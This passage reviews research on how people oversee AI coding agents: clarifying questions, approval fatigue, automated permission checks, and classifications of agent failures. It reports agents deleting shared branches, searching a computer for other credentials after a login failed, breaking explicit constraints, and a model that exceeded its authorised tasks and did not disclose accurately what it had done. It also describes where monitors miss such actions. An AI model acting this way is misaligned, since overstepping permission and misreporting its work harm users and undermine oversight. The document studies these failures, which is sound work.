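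The user is the operator and mostly works in supervisory control. After giving a written instruction, the user can approve individual steps, interrupt the agent or check the result. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code typically works for about 45 seconds before it stops, but in early January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. During a turn, the user can see little of the agent's state except its commands and what it writes about them. Unlike an autopilot's display, which shows its mode, the agent's account of its work comes from the same model that does the work and may be wrong.

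### What an instruction leaves open

A written instruction usually contains more information about the goal than a push on a joystick, but it is seldom complete. According to Ji and colleagues, an instruction can leave unclear which operation the user wants, which object the operation applies to, or how far its effects may reach. In an example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" in a software project, where a branch is a separate line of work. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

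Agents fill these gaps from context, such as earlier messages, project files and the names of things, but context can also mislead them. When another user wrote "cancel my job", the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

Acting on the most probable interpretation is a poor rule when some mistakes do far more harm than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent is 90% sure the user wants the branches on the server deleted as well as the local copies. Deleting the server branches wrongly is a loss of 100 units, leaving them in place wrongly is a loss of 1 because the user has to repeat the request, and asking is a loss of 0.5. The expected loss is 10 for deleting everything and 0.9 for deleting only the local copies, so the agent should ask, even though its interpretation is probably right. If it were only 20% sure, deleting only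 the local copies would have an expected loss of 0.2, so it should do that without asking.

### Whether agents ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested how much agents gain from asking clarifying questions. They used 500 real software problems, each with tests to check the repair. In one version, the agent received the full description of the problem. In another, it received a summary that left out much of the detail. In the third, it received the summary but could question a simulated user, a second language model that had the full description and the locations of the files to change.

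Every model solved significantly more problems when it could ask than with the summary alone, with an improvement of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its success rate with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. However, the prompt in this experiment required the agents to ask. In a separate test, agents received either the full description or the summary and had to decide for themselves:

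| Model | Prompt | Asked when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Neutral | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strongly encouraged to ask | 82% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Neutral | 43% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strongly encouraged to ask | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Either | 0% | 0% |

Encouragement made Claude Sonnet 4 ask more selectively but made Llama ask about almost everything. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would miss questions from an agent that discovered a gap later. The simulated user may also have been more cooperative than a real one. The models are now old.

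Newer models still have difficulty judging when to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models solved 75 to 89% of tasks within three attempts when they had all the information, but only 4 to 24% when they had to notice what was missing and ask for it. The benchmark also penalises needless questions by scoring agents on the harmonic mean of the percentage of gaps they uncover and the percentage of their questions that are useful. An agent that asks 50 questions and uncovers four of a task's five gaps gets 80% on the first measure and 8% on the second, for a combined score of 14.5%.

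The timing of an agent's questions also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models incomplete workplace tasks and a tool for asking the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, with its first question coming on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

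Questions asked after work has begun may come too late. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compared agents that asked all their questions before writing code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. Two recent models each attempted the same 100 tasks both ways. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded on 30 tasks only when it asked everything beforehand, and on seven only when it could keep asking. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the numbers were 29 and three. This may be because each late answer overturned decisions the agent had already built on. Unlike the robot arm, which received new evidence with each joystick input, a software agent may learn nothing more from the user until it asks.

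Ji and colleagues studied what agents do when an instruction is vague. They wrote 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting a temporary file or restarting a service, and worded each in 32 ways, for 2,208 prompts. The correct action for each task stayed the same, so any change in behaviour came from the wording. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent affected the wrong object, went further than necessary or both in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Agents affected the wrong object mainly because the instruction was vague about which object it meant. They were almost as ready to act when the wording placed the task on a shared or live system, where a mistake would do more harm.

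These percentages do not estimate how often agents make such mistakes in ordinary work, because only two of the 32 wordings were fully explicit about both the action and the object, and the researchers had turned off the approval requests that might have let a user stop the agent.

### Approvals, interruptions and questions in practice

Claude Code originally asked for approval by default before running commands or changing files. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. People who keep using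 an agent for hundreds of sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the requests they receive. Most requests are probably safe, so this figure alone does not show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they judge a whole plan more critically than a single command.

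Anthropic also had a research vendor test 1,053 paid participants. During a coding session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, a decline that resembles the lapses in Bainbridge's vigilance studies. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making such checks the default in place of individual approvals. Simon Willison, who accepts that constant requests tire users, pointed out that 11% of the commands would still get through.

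The company that sells the agent published the study in a product announcement. Participants also worked in a test environment, where they had no files of their own to lose. They might have read the requests more carefully on a real project, so 13.6% may be too low for such work.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent data set, contains almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5 to 5.2% of turns, while it stopped to ask for clarification in about 3%. Anthropic's February study, by contrast, found that Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The two studies covered different developers and may have defined a question differently. Anthropic's reasons for stopping included requests for passwords and test results, and only 13% of the stops were to clarify vague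 or incomplete requests.

The developers studied in *SWE-chat* corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted the agent. Most of their control therefore came after the agent had acted. Correcting the agent afterwards works well for code they can still change, but not for a message it has already sent.

### Misread goals, exceeded permission and changed goals

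A user's correction can mean that the agent misread the goal, that it understood the goal but exceeded its permission, or that the user has changed the goal. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding-agent sessions, including some from an earlier release of *SWE-chat*. A language model extracted and classified 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something the agent had done. When two people checked a sample, 93% of the episodes were genuine.

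In 27% of episodes, the agent misread what the developer wanted. The instruction left out something important in 44% of those. For example, an agent asked to add pagination built an endlessly scrolling page when the developer wanted separate pages. In Pizziol and colleagues' terms, this is an epistemic conflict.

An agent can have the right goal and still do something the user has not authorised, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent that could not log in to a service began searching the computer for other credentials. To avoid this, the agent needs to estimate which methods the user would accept, because a better estimate of the user's goal would not help. These limits on methods are much like the constraints in Schneider's framework for pilots.

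In Tang and colleagues' data, agents broke an explicit constraint in 38% of episodes and went beyond the request on their own initiative in 10%. Both figures are imperfect counts of exceeded permission, because the broken constraints include minor ones, such as a request to stop asking for confirmation, and in 39% of the episodes in which agents went beyond the request, they had also misread the developer's intent. Someone reading a log of the deleted branches might not be able to tell whether the agent had misread the developer's intent or exceeded its permission. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, but in most of those the agent had crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do.

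OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a model partly because it exceeded its permissions, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The company announced the decision on 28 September. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and it did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

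Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of stopping early. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits. An agent that tries to get around every obstacle may also try to get around a missing permission. The press accounts, which rely on a Wall Street Journal report, establish OpenAI's reason for the decision but not how often the model exceeded its limits.

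An agent that understood the goal and stayed within its permissions can still come into conflict with a user who changes the goal midway. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request while the agent was working. Even capable agents often kept acting on outdated assumptions or failed to adjust their earlier actions to fit the new goal. For instance, if a user switches a hotel booking from Friday to Saturday, the agent may also have to cancel the Friday booking.

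Changes of goal seem less common than the other two failures. Baumann and colleagues classed users as "mind changers" in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of other sessions. In Anthropic's February study, 5% of interruptions were to change requirements. Both studies used a language model to make these classifications, and a user who discovers what they want by seeing a first attempt could fit more than one category.

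### Which earlier methods carry over

The calculation for deciding whether to ask the user a question applies to software agents almost unchanged, since it needs only the probabilities of the possible meanings and the penalties for mistakes and questions. Estimating those probabilities is harder. In the kitchen videos, a vision-language model's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, and there was a similar problem with the agents that asked about complete descriptions as often as incomplete ones.

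Comparing the human's intent with the automation's also applies to software agents. A user who reads an agent's plan makes much the same comparison as Lee's mode-confusion detector, but before any work begins. The 39% rejection rate suggests that users find many mismatches this way. But a plan covers only the steps the agent expects to take. The agent that searched for credentials, for example, did so after an unexpected error.

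Anthropic's automated check compares each of an AI agent's actions with the user's instructions. An early version missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

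Letting the user decide protects less than it seems to. As in the off-switch game, deferring to a person helps only if the person's choice is informative. If 1% of commands are dangerous, and users approve 86% of those, as in Anthropic's test, and 97% of the safe ones, an approval lowers the probability that a command is dangerous only from 1% to 0.89%.

The searches for mode confusion need a complete list of modes and of the events that change them. Such a list can be made for part of an agent, such as Claude Code's permission setting. A user who clicked "don't ask again" last week may wrongly expect Claude Code to ask for permission today. Claude Code also switches by itself from automatic checking to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A model checker could search these rules for cases that would surprise a user, but it could not search the agent's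 whole behaviour, which depends on the conversation, the files it has read and a model whose responses nobody can list in advance.

Goal inference for the robot arm also relied on a short list of possible goals. Bayes' rule and the tests for a missing goal both need such a list, but no designer can list every program a user might want. An agent can instead write a few candidates itself and let the user choose. Offering such a choice was the most common reason Claude stopped in Anthropic's February study, accounting for 35% of stops. If the user reads the options and rejects them all, the right one is missing.
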